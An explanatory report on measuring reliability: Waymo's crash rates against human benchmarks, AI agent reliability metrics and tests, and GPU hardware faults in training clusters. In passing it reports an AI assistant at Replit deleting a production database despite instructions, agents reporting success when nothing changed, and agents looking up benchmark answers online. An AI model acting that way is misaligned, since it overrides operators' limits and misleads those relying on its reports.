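|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 437 | about 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 1,024 | about 183 |

With three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the serious-crash rate is 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper end is about 85% below the human benchmark, so the mileage is enough to support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on these streets. The evidence on injuries of all severities is even stronger because it comes from many more crashes.

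The latest improvement in the serious-crash rate deserves some caution. The figures to March 2026 in Alvarez's *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (2026) also imply about three serious crashes, so Waymo seems to have driven some 50 million more miles without another. But Waymo takes the severity of an injury from police reports and classes it as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so a recent crash could still be added to the count.

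Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Los Angeles is much better evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten there.

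The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Waymo's mileage does not yet support claims about deaths. The company does not compare them separately because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. The serious-injury figures imply that Waymo had at most about three fatal crashes. If it had three, its cars would look no better than average, and if it had none, the record would still fall just short of the 275-million-mile threshold.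 The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads.

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Alvarez, so it could reach 435 million miles, enough to support the claim after one death, in spring 2027. Until then, the company cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful supporting evidence, but it depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

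### The insurance institute's analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes.

The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no actual crash. That left 736 crashes from all companies. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. An airbag deployment counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes were judged reportable, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving without a human.

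Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be between roughly 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgements add uncertainty, but human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so errors in those judgements could explain the whole difference only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 140 Waymo crashes.

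The IIHS results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reported a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure covers only injury crashes, while the IIHS figure includes crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes in all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement is the best answer to the objection that Waymo built its own benchmark, although the two analyses are not entirely independent because IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

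### What the crash rate leaves out

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

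Waymo correctly replied that there were no injuries or collisions, but this also means that these events add nothing to its crash rate. The published comparison would not have shown the problem anyway, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

The same gap affects cars that block a street or delay a fire engine. If another vehicle hits a stationary Waymo, the crash counts, but a delay without a collision does not. NHTSA decided against requiring reports of near misses because it would create extra work for companies. Regulators who want to measure these failures need a measure of exposure other than miles driven. For construction zones, they would have to know how many closures the cars encountered and how often human drivers enter closures by mistake, and police crash records contain neither number.

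Critics also question whether Waymo should combine miles from different years. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. Waymo replies that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total and that shorter periods would contain too few crashes to analyse. More than a third of the 271 million miles come from the first half of 2026, which weakens the objection, but an average over several years can't show whether the latest update made the cars worse.

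*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. This probably explains part of the reduction in injuries, since an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure and a human-driven car always has at least a driver. It can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments are also 82% less frequent.

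The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so beating it does not prove that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this with insurance claims from 25 million miles. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. No one has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone.

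Reimer thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about a nineteenth of the human benchmark, more than one order of magnitude lower. Its rate of injury crashes in general is about a sixth of the benchmark.

### Other operators

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. They may also ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operating envelope. Without the description, outsiders would struggle to separate serious crashes from trivial ones as IIHS did.

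A crash count is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. IIHS attributed ten police-reportable crashes to Zoox over four years. That would be five crashes per million miles if Zoox drove 2 million miles in that time, a higher rate than human drivers have, but one per million if it drove 10 million, a lower rate than Waymo's.

Tesla's robotaxis present the same difficulty, because comparing them with Waymo's requires an estimate of Tesla's driverless mileage, and any error in that estimate changes the result in proportion. Tesla also sells cars with Level 2 driver assistance, for which even crash counts are hard to compare between manufacturers. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. As NHTSA points out, a company with better data may therefore report more crashes than one with poorer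 data. A crash rate for driver assistance would also reflect the performance of both the human supervisor and the software, so it would not show how the car performs alone.

States can ask for more data than the federal government. Virginia's transport department, VDOT, notes that California requires operators to submit their mileage along with incident reports. But IIHS found that neither the California nor the federal database makes it easy to compare driverless cars with human drivers, and considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. NHTSA describes its order as an early-warning system for defects, and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The agency can investigate a single alarming crash without knowing the mileage, but it could easily miss a gradual decline in safety. For example, if a software update doubled a company's crash rate in a month when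 the company halved its driving, the number of reports would stay the same.

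## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Most evidence on the reliability of AI agents comes from test tasks rather than records of real use, such as Waymo's mileage. Testers usually report the average share of tasks that an agent completes. An average of 90% could mean that the airline's agent always fails on one of ten kinds of request, or that it fails one time in ten on every kind. In the first case, the airline could send those requests to its staff, but it has no such remedy in the second, because any conversation could fail.

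### Counting repeated attempts

To find out how an agent's failures are spread, testers run each task several times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent completes a task with probability ρ and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k = ρ^k.

Pass@k suits work that someone can check before using it, such as code, where a programmer can test several versions. Pass^k is a better measure for agents that issue refunds, because a wrong payment takes effect immediately.

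An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 43% chance of completing the same task eight times in a row (0.9^8). This probability is called pass^8. Another agent also averages 90%, but it completes half of the tasks every time and the other half 80% of the time. Its pass^8 is about 58%, the average of 100% and 17% (0.8^8). Both agents have an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), so neither pass@8 nor the average success rate distinguishes them.

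With a limited number of runs, testers have to estimate pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), by Microsoft researchers Milletarì and Kundu, explains the standard method. If C of N runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the C successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all N runs. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

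### Repeated tests of recent models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the records and no others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. Opus 5's average success rate was nine points higher, but it completed 2.7 times as many tasks on every attempt.

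The figures also imply that Opus 5 averaged only 36% on the tasks it did not complete every time. A company that knew which tasks these were could assign them to its staff instead.

The gap between average and repeated success depends on the task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on 467 workflows that require long chains of calls to other software. When models had to succeed five times in a row, the strongest models' success rates fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell by 26.3 points.

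The best model can also depend on whether the user gets several attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A stable benchmark score is poor evidence that an agent is consistent. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most of any model, but its overall score varied the least because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others.

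### Twelve metrics in four groups

Repeated success is only one part of the profile that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They use twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
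| | Resources | How steady cost, time and the number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools or connections fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or parameter names change |
| | Prompts | Accuracy when users word a request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes receive higher confidence than failures |
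| | Brier score | How close the confidence for each task is to its result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the breaches are |

For *outcome consistency*, the tester finds the share p of successful runs for each task and averages

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Some agents do fail this steadily. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents never got a task right in all three attempts when it required one particular type of decision. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent, because one that succeeds half the time by pure chance scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

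*Fault robustness* is accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. A weak agent can do well on this metric, since one that completes 20% of tasks with or without faults scores 1.

For *calibration*, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and calculated

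1 − sum of (share of tasks in the group × |success rate − average confidence|).

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 of 100 tasks and completes 75% of them, then reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and completes 60% of them. Its calibration score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.91. An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. If it reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but the airline cannot use its confidence to decide which conversations to check.

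The combined *safety* score weights breaches by their severity:

1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of those breaches).

A minor breach has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1, and a task with several breaches gets the weight of its most serious breach. If the refund agent commits eight minor breaches, one medium and one serious in 1,000 tasks, the average severity is 0.35 and the score is 1 − 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.9965. An agent with 14 breaches, all minor, gets the same score, although an airline would probably prefer it. The weights are also open to dispute. GPT-4o, which judges the breaches, is instructed to class the exposure of personal data as high severity, but the formula gives it a weight of only 0.5.

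Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three groups, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. They also accept that some metrics do not suit every job. For example, consistency is a fault in a brainstorming assistant if it suggests the same ideas every time.

### What the tests of 15 models found

The experiment tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, then tested the agents with reworded requests, altered data formats and a 20% chance of a fault in each call to a tool or other service.

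Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency hardly improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

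How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 17% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has an accuracy of 75% and a reliability score of 0.87. The highest-ranked agent's error rate is therefore about 70% lower, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is nearly 60% lower. Measured this way, progress in accuracy and progress in reliability look much more alike than they do on a graph of raw scores.

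Rewording requests hurt the agents' performance more than tool faults did. Across the 15 agents, the scores on the tracker average 0.86 for reworded requests and 0.97 for faults. However, the faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would then reach the agent. The experiment therefore does not show that agents would cope with a longer failure, such as a payment system that is down all afternoon.

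The test software can also distort the results. The researchers found that some agents had looked up GAIA's answers on public websites, and that a missing component had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet. They fixed both problems for the final version. The spreadsheet fault shows that a tester's mistake can look like a perfectly consistent failure by the agent.

The newest model in the tracker is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Li and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but measured repeated success, not calibration or the effect of rewording. Their results suggest that newer models are still inconsistent, but don't show whether the other weaknesses persist.

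### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because, until an agent is nearly perfect, its accuracy does not show whether it fails on a fixed set of tasks or unpredictably. They agree that an agent that never made a mistake would also be perfectly consistent and could justifiably be certain of every answer, so separate measurement might become unnecessary if capability keeps improving. However, they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep moving to harder ones.

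Results from newer models give each side some support. On *APIFlow-Bench*, the strongest models were also the most consistent, as the objection predicts. But Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differed greatly in consistency despite having fairly similar averages. An airline whose agent completes 99.9% of refund requests may learn little more from measuring outcome consistency, but it would still need to know whether the remaining 0.1% are refusals or payments to the wrong person.

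### Breaking tools and connections on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure in one part of a system to see how the rest responds. Its use on live services is called chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix. The paper applies fault injection to agents. To test an agent, engineers add a program that intercepts replies from the agent's tools or language model and alters some of them. They run the same tasks with and without the alterations and compare the results.

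Handling tools seems to be a major weakness of agents. Li and colleagues classified about 80% of failed attempts, averaged across models, as problems with tools. Typically, the agent did not recover from an error or a failed search, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, alters the replies that an agent receives from its language model. It can return a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters or the wrong format. The tester can inject a fault once, in the first three calls, in 30% of calls or in every call. The tool has 65 settings, including combinations.

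Tan and colleagues tested how five agent designs handle faults such as crashes and replies that are cut short. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, the faults lowered the programming benchmark score of MapCoder, which passes its work through a fixed series of steps, by an average of 49 percentage points. The score of AutoGen, in which several agents discuss the problem, fell by 19 points. Replies that were cut short did more damage than crashes, because agents noticed a crash and tried again but treated a shortened reply as complete. Attempts to diagnose the cause of a failure afterwards were right only 4.3% of the time.

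The researchers conclude that an agent's design, not the choice of model, determines its robustness, but their figures support only part of this. MapCoder did worst with all four language models they tried, but another design, EvoMAC, lost the least performance of any design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other three models.

*AgentCheck* (2026) alters the replies from tools instead and also found that hidden faults do the most harm. The five agents it tested passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. Each agent took only ten tests for each type of fault. Even so, the results give another reason to doubt the high fault scores on Princeton's tracker, because 90% of the faults in Princeton's experiment were visible errors such as timeouts.

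The airline should therefore test its refund agent with last year's fare table and with a payment system that does not respond. It should also check the records after each run, because the agent may report success when nothing has changed. It needs a separate test for attackers who hide instructions in the data the agent reads, because random faults do not simulate such attacks.

### How many tasks and repeats

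A tester with a limited budget has to choose between adding tasks and repeating the ones already in the test. Milletarì and Kundu show how each affects the uncertainty of the average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the average = (V + W/N) / M,

where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the randomness within a task. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

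For the agent that always completes half of its tasks and completes the rest 80% of the time, V is 0.01 and W is 0.08. A budget of 2,000 runs then gives these margins of error:

| Tasks | Runs of each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | ±2.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | ±1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | ±1.3 points |

Running 2,000 different tasks once gives the best estimate of the average but cannot show which tasks have results that vary between runs. Even five repeats reveal little about a single task. At 95% confidence, an agent that succeeds five times out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, and one that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could have a rate as low as about 86%.

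The margin of error grows when tasks differ more in difficulty. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 26 tasks with five runs each give a margin of about 13 percentage points. The τ-bench part of the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues was this size, so it could easily rank two similar models in the wrong order. Testers comparing two versions of an agent should run both on the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set.

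Measuring rare failures takes far more runs. Li and colleagues' test, with 10,140 attempts per model, is large for an agent benchmark. If an agent made no forbidden payment in that many independent attempts, the tester could rule out a rate above about one in 3,400. But the test repeats 507 tasks, so it gives weaker evidence than independent attempts would. Supporting the airline's own claim would take about 28,400 requests without a failure.

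For decisions about deployment, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the test and keeping the metrics separate, so a good score on one cannot offset a bad score on another. It also suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. The airline could start with 400 cases drawn from real requests and run each five times, then run cases with inconsistent results and those involving large sums 20 times. It would repeat the test with reworded messages and injected faults. This should be enough to reject a poor agent or choose between two that differ by several points. The airline would need a pilot or staged release with many more requests to gather evidence about rare wrong payments.

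### Failure rates in live use

None of these experiments measures how often an agent fails in real use. Researchers wrote the tasks, so the mix may differ from what customers ask for. Li and colleagues' simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds. Zhou and colleagues found that success fell when real people replaced simulated ones. An agent that completes 66.5% of test attempts could do better at a company with simpler requests or worse at one with less patient customers.

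A reliability score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent has an 87% chance of running for a month without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues explain that calculating such a probability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stable operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. An airline can define all three for refund chats, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to its own service.

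Calculating a failure rate also requires a record of how much the agents were used, which operators rarely keep, according to Pan and colleagues. They want public registries of AI failures to include the number of systems in use and the hours worked or tool calls made. The unit has to be clear, because an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its tool calls and needs 20 calls per request will make at least one error in about 2% of requests.

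Without such records, researchers cannot check whether a good test score predicts fewer failures in service. Rabanser and colleagues argue in hindsight that their metrics could have given warning of three well-known incidents, but they did not test the products involved. In one of these incidents, the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

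The airline could log every request and the version of the agent that handled it, then have staff review a random sample. If they found six wrong refunds in 2,000 conversations, the estimated failure rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.65%. Counting complaints would take less work, but customers who receive too much money are unlikely to complain.

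## Hardware faults in data centres and devices

Even a well-tested agent depends on the chips that run it. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, or on similar accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server typically holds eight GPUs. A few servers may be enough to run an agent that answers an airline's customers, but developers train large models on tens of thousands of GPUs, and at that scale hardware faults are routine.

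### How faults reach a model

In a *crash*, a chip or server stops working, for example because a GPU loses its connection to the rest of the server. A customer waiting for an answer gets an error message, or a delay while another server takes over. A training run usually stops, because the GPUs exchange results after every step and all of them wait for the missing one. Engineers then replace the server and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

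In a *detected memory error*, stored bits flip and the hardware detects the change. GPU memory has extra check bits that can correct one flipped bit and detect two. If the hardware can't correct an error, it can end the program or stop using the damaged part of the memory, so the wrong value normally doesn't spread. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a US supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, where these measures limited the damage in about 71% of uncorrectable memory errors. One uncontained error continued for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset the GPU.

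*Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware produces wrong data without warning. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a computation that sometimes returned a size of zero for a non-empty file, so the software skipped the file and a database lost it. In a chatbot, a wrong number might change nothing, change a word or garble the reply. Meta (2025) warns that corruption in a live model can affect thousands of users and bypass privacy rules. In training, a wrong value can spread to every GPU when the GPUs next exchange data. It may turn into "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero, which can spread until the run halts. If the run doesn't halt, training continues with a damaged model.

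*Gradual wear* makes a chip slower or its errors more frequent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Operators repeatedly excluded two servers that slowed down training. Slow servers don't necessarily produce an error code, so the operators noticed these two only by comparing the speed of different training sessions.

### Why large training runs fail often

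*Mean time to failure* is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If 100 servers run for 30 days and 15 of them fail, the mean time to failure is 3,000/15 = 200 days. The failure rate is the inverse, here 5 per 1,000 server-days. Chip engineers usually count *failures in time* (FIT), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A chip with a mean time to failure of 2 million hours has a rate of 500 FIT. A million such chips would have a failure about every two hours during their normal life, but each chip will wear out long before it reaches 2 million hours, or 228 years.

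Suppose each server fails at a constant rate r, independently of the others. The chance that one server runs for a time t without failing is e^(−rt), so the chance that all N servers do is

(e^(−rt))^N = e^(−Nrt).

A job that needs all N servers, each with a failure rate of r, fails as often as a single machine with a failure rate of Nr, so its mean time to failure is 1/(Nr).

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, measured the failure rate r on two Meta clusters over 11 months. The first had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days. A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers, so it would fail every 1/(2,048 × 0.0065) = 0.075 days, or 1.8 hours. A job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. The study gives 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but the measured rate implies about 29 hours. The 7.9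 hours may be an error, because the study also gives about 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

The table applies the formula to other published data. The figures for Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, are based on 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, and are calculated as if all 16,384 ran throughout. The last row comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

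| Cluster or job | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Implied time between failures with 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta research cluster 1 (A100 GPUs) | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Meta research cluster 2 (A100 GPUs) | 2.3 | 5.0 hours |
| Llama 3 training (H100 GPUs) | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Lablup's cluster, 2025 (B200 GPUs) | 4.9 | 2.4 hours |
| Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 5.1 hours |

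The table does not show that B200 GPUs are less reliable than H100s. Lablup recorded only 17 failures, so the 95% interval for its failure rate is 2.9 to 7.9, and it counted some slowdowns as failures. Rates also change over time. On Meta's first research cluster, the monthly average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5. It sometimes rose because engineers had added a health check that detected failures they had previously missed.

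The formula can also underestimate how often jobs fail on larger clusters. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, should fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which might explain part of the difference.

How much a failure costs depends on how quickly the job recovers. Kokolis and colleagues measure this with the *effective training time ratio*, the share of elapsed time in which training makes progress. For a long job that doesn't have to queue, it is roughly

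(1 − (u + c/2)/M) / (1 + w/c),

where M is the mean time to failure, u the time to restart, c the time between checkpoints and w the time to save one. Each failure costs the restart time plus, on average, half of the work between two checkpoints. The best interval between checkpoints is about √(2wM). If restarting and saving take five minutes each, a job that fails every 1.8 hours should save every 33 minutes and makes progress about 70% of the time. A job that fails every five hours should save every 55 minutes and makes progress 82% of the time.

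Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had a much higher productive share, at 95% to 97%, although it must have failed every two or three hours. At 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to ten minutes, which would leave only eight of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the GPUs into groups so that the others can continue while one restarts. This reduced the delay to three minutes and raised the productive share to 80%.

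Memory was the most common cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, at 23%, but on Delta, GPU memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. Most of Delta's GPUs were older models, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that each H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. Silent corruption and invalid numbers caused 5.5% of Meta's interruptions, but engineers needed between several hours and several days to find each cause. They traced all 37 cases to seven servers.

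### What silent corruption does to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real corruption on 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. The researchers paired each server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. The software fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference had to come from corruption.

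When the researchers checked the main calculations inside the model, three of the 15 servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. They also measured the effect on the gradient, the set of corrections that training applies to the model's weights after each step, and found it was never off by more than 5.1%.

In the next experiment, the researchers let the errors accumulate while training models from scratch. The training loss, which measures the model's error on its training data, was almost identical on all servers, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy model. Monitoring the loss alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

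The researchers also trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's model, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data. However, one faulty server's model scored 0% on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover.

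A developer would notice a score of zero but could easily mistake a small loss of accuracy for ordinary variation. The experiment does not show how often either happens in a large training run, where a faulty server does only a small share of the work but may keep doing it for months.

Checking for invalid numbers catches few silent data corruptions. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA GPU. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced NaN or infinity. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors changed only one bit, so experiments that imitate corruption by flipping one bit at a time may not be realistic.

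### Finding faulty chips in service

Operators can screen machines for faulty chips during maintenance or while they are in production. Meta's Fleetscanner tests servers during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that fails just after a test could corrupt work for weeks. Another Meta tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work and covers the fleet in days. A third, Hardware Sentinel, looks for software errors that keep occurring on the same processor core, without running tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

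Generic tests miss many faults because a chip may fail only on particular numbers. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard tests missed more than 60% of them. When the researchers repeated the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Temperature readings and memory-error counts looked normal.

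Hardware also needs testing after it enters service, and a cluster that passes may need testing again within months. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared about a year later. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. A constant failure rate is therefore only an approximation.

A more direct method is to do the same calculation twice and compare the results. Google repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares each chip's results, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats confirmed a hardware error, so about 15 in every 100,000 steps had a confirmed error. Google previously needed many hours to find a faulty machine this way. The method misses any error too small to make a step look suspicious.

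Repeating everything would double the cost, so engineers use checksums. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. For matrices A and B, the row totals of the product AB must equal A multiplied by the row totals of B. For example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with totals of 41 and 93.
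- The row totals of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93.

If a faulty chip calculates 54 instead of 50, the second total becomes 97 and no longer matches the first. But AI chips round numbers heavily to save time, so the totals often differ slightly even on healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues found that checksums could not reliably distinguish corruption from rounding.

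*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that largely solved this problem at ByteDance by calculating the checksums from more precise numbers inside the GPU. When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS waits for an idle moment, repeats the calculation and compares the results bit by bit. It also compares results that training calculates twice anyway. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, although some corruption may have escaped every method. AEGIS detected all eight faulty machines in a comparison with the vendor's own diagnostic tests, which take hours and detected two. These machines had all passed strict tests before entering service, so the comparison understates how well the vendor's tests would do on a random sample of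 faulty machines.

AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, which amounts to about 300,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly 17,000 GPU-hours per incident, equivalent to running a cluster of 10,000 GPUs for 1.7 hours. If an undetected fault would otherwise waste a day of training, the system saves many times more GPU time than it uses.

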